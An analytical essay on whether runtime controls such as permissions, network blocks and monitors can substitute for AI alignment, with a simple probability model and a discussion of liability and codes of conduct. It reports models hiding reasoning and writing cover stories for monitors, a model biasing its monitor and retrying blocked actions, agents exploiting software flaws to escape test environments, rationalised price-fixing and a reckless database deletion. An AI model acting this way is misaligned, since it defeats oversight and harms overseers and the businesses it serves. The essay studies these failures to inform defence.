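An agent can do some kinds of harm using only the permissions its job requires. Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business evaluation after earlier describing it as unethical. If Ruth's shop gave an agent the job of setting prices, the policy engine would receive a series of valid price changes. A rule against contacting competitors would help, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it. Svoboda's comparison with legislators applies here, because laws have gaps too. Societies manage despite those gaps partly because most people have some idea of what a law is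 for and don't routinely look for ways around it.

Containment may also weaken as models improve. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many employees at the two laboratories no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The sources said rapid progress had made these models difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for their monitors. One researcher expects that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many existing schemes will then "sort of go out the window". Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

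The report has many sources who work close to the models or know people who do, but they are anonymous, and the report doesn't describe the tests. "Contain" could mean that a model broke out of an isolated machine or that it persuaded a monitor, which would need different fixes. Deceiving people and monitors doesn't open a network connection that a firewall has closed. But a capable model can look for a flaw in the software that keeps the connection closed, as OpenAI's agents did on their way to Hugging Face. Defenders can use the same models to find such flaws first. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence, but that it is too early to be certain.

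Staff at both laboratories are debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This seems right, since a model used internally may have access to the code and computers the laboratory uses to build its successors.

Deception is as much a problem for alignment as for containment, because a model that can fool a monitor may also fool the people testing it before release. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. Anyone who gives up on containment because models are becoming too clever therefore can't simply rely on training instead.

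### The case for both

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as planned. It still writes that secure infrastructure "will always be only one of several necessary layers of defense", and that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail. Anthropic sells its models partly on their safety, so this view serves its interests, but it expressed the view while describing its own models' faults.

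McKerchar of Sophos, who also counts a model's behaviour as an extra layer of defence, was somewhat encouraged that the research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company. He was writing the day after Anthropic's first disclosure, and Anthropic later found that the model had stopped largely by luck. His broader point still holds. A safeguard that works some of the time prevents some harm, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

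Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, shows how training could make outside controls work better. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the code is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that models would have to accept being shut down and fail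 a task rather than work around the rules.

Suppose the policy engine refuses to let Ruth's agent run its migration. A model trained to follow the draft code would stop and tell her, while another model might try the general query tool instead. The same gateway and rules protect the shop better with the first model. This training makes the model less likely to attempt harm and also makes the controls harder to defeat.

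When Microsoft published the draft, it hadn't yet used it in training, so nobody knows how well this would work. When a monitor blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried something similar, which shows how this could go wrong.

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct treats "containing, controlling, and aligning" superintelligent AI as a single challenge, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). Less than a month later, Nadella set alignment aside. The two positions are reasonably compatible because Suleyman's division trains models, while Nadella was addressing companies that mostly have to use models as supplied.

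### A small model of the two layers

Some simple arithmetic helps to show when the two kinds of safeguard replace each other. Let p be the chance that a model attempts something harmful in a given action, and let q be the chance that the controls then miss it. The chance of harm is:

harm per action = p × q

If p is 1% and q is 10%, the chance of harm is 0.1%, or one action in a thousand. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, and are far too high for a real company to accept.

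The formula's estimate is accurate only if q is. A company usually measures q with attacks written for the test. The harmful actions its own model attempts may be harder to catch, because the fault that causes an attempt can also defeat the control. For example, Mythos 5's biased reasoning led the monitor reading it to conclude that the real internet was a simulation. If this happened with every attempt, q would be close to 100% and the chance of harm would be close to 1%, ten times the original estimate.

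A more realistic case is that only some attempts come from a shared fault. Call their share s, and assume that the controls miss all of these and the usual fraction of the rest:

harm per action = p × [s + (1 − s) × q]

| Share of attempts from a shared fault (s) | Harm per action |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.19% |
| 50% | 0.55% |
| 100% | 1.00% |

If only one attempt in ten comes from a shared fault, the chance of harm almost doubles. A company therefore has good reason to choose controls that don't fail for the same reasons as its model. Permissions and network blocks are good candidates because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of what the agent wrote. For monitors, Nadella recommends using more than one model so that none checks its own work. That should help, although models from different companies may still share some blind spots.

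A single value of q also hides large differences between harms. For a connection that a firewall blocks, q is close to zero, so p hardly matters. For price-fixing by an agent with permission to set prices, q may be close to 100% because no rule covers it, and almost all the protection has to come from a low p. A company that averaged the two would underestimate its firewall and overestimate its protection against price-fixing.

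### When safety gains buy more autonomy

Suppose the agents at Ruth's company take 100,000 actions a day, with no shared faults. The third column below shows how many harmful actions would get through. The last column shows how many actions the company could allow instead if it tolerated 100 harmful ones a day.

| Attempts (p) | Missed by controls (q) | Harmful actions in 100,000 | Actions allowed for 100 harmful ones |
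|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 50 | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5 | 2,000,000 |

Better controls that halve q prevent 50 harmful actions a day with the worse model but only five with the better one. If the company keeps its use of agents fixed, improving either the model or the controls makes improving the other less valuable. The two are substitutes, so a company with a very good model could reasonably spend less on controls.

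The last column shows the opposite. If the company expands its use of agents until harm returns to its previous level, halving q allows 100,000 more actions a day with the worse model and a million more with the better one. Each safeguard makes the other more valuable, so a company that wants to hand over as much work as possible would want to improve both.

Many companies seem likely to take the second course. Svoboda recommends governance partly because it makes AI delivery "trustworthy enough to scale", and warns that companies without it will stall. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in its coding agent, so users approve fewer actions, and GitHub now lets customers skip some approvals it used to require. A company that reacts to a safer model by running more agents may have as many harmful actions as before.

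More autonomy can also mean broader permissions, which aren't in the table. If Ruth's company lets its agents change the live shop as well as staging, each harmful action that gets through will do more damage, so the total damage could rise even if the number of incidents falls.

The two safeguards remain substitutes in some cases. If a hospital uses an agent only to sort appointment requests and has no plans to give it other tasks, the hospital can buy whichever safeguard is cheaper.

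### Function, effort and responsibility

Controls can perform the function of alignment for some harms but not others. They can replace it completely for the hot dog classifier, and almost completely for a forbidden network connection as long as the block holds. Progent's fixed rules came close to replacing it in the prompt injection tests. Controls can't replace it for a pricing agent that drifts into price-fixing. If the fears of Mills's sources prove correct, they also couldn't replace it for a model able to get through any barrier.

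Whether runtime governance takes effort away from alignment depends on where its money and people come from. In two cases at Anthropic, the controls drew resources from product and capabilities work. The company moved about 150 engineers from product work, not alignment research, into security, reliability and privacy. Its spokesperson also told Mills that it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, to allow for more security work.

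Kapoor and Narayanan's advice would take resources from alignment only if a laboratory followed it within a fixed safety budget. In the small model, they think the next pound spent will lower harm more through q than through p, because laboratories have left known methods of control unused. That argument is good in 2026, but it will weaken as laboratories adopt the cheap methods and have to pay for difficult ones, so it doesn't justify a permanent shift away from alignment.

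The signs of displacement are clearest for responsibility. Nadella writes that companies can't outsource responsibility for what AI does on their behalf, and Microsoft's contracts reflect the same view. Besides its draft code for models, Microsoft has a code that binds customers. As of July 2025, this *AI Code of Conduct* required customers to implement robust security and access controls and banned any use that can harm people, organisations or society, including by applications that act autonomously. Its 2024 *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* called for "meaningful human oversight" as appropriate for the application.

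Such duties are reasonable, because only the customer knows what its agents are for and what they can access. But the ban on harmful uses is so broad that a customer might struggle to blame the model for anything. The draft code for models doesn't correct this imbalance for every customer, because it covers Microsoft's own models but not the ones it hosts (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). A company that uses another laboratory's model through Microsoft has no assurance under the draft about how that model will behave.

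Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Nadella about controls but disagree about who is responsible. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Liability is straightforward to assign for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI trained and ran the agents. It is harder to assign in the PocketOS case, because Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent, Railway accepted the request and PocketOS left the token in a file.

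The least cost avoider principle, a legal idea mentioned in their 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, could help. It places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the lost database, that was probably Railway, which needed only to delay deletions, or PocketOS, which could have moved the token. But a model's tendency to act recklessly affects every customer who uses it, and one laboratory can correct that tendency in training more cheaply than thousands of customers can write rules against its effects.

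After Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein suggested that companies check whether their contracts with model providers and sandbox vendors require notice of incidents that begin in the vendor's environment and spread to their own. The firm observed that in both laboratories' cases, the party that caused the incident held the main record of it. A notice clause would help a customer, but it probably would not have helped the owners of the fifteen systems that installed Mythos 5's package from a public registry.

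Lowenstein also argues that, for a deployer, the practical question is the same whether the model, the software around it or a vendor's configuration caused an incident. That is true during the incident, but if deployers never ask about the cause afterwards, laboratories will have less reason to fix their models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence moves some responsibility back towards developers. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum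 standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Much will depend on whether the standards for internal controls cover how a laboratory trains its models and tests their dispositions, or only how it contains and monitors them. The narrower standards would be tempting because an auditor can check a firewall far more easily than a disposition. A laboratory could then pass its audit with a reckless model behind a good firewall, and sell that model to customers whose firewalls nobody has audited.
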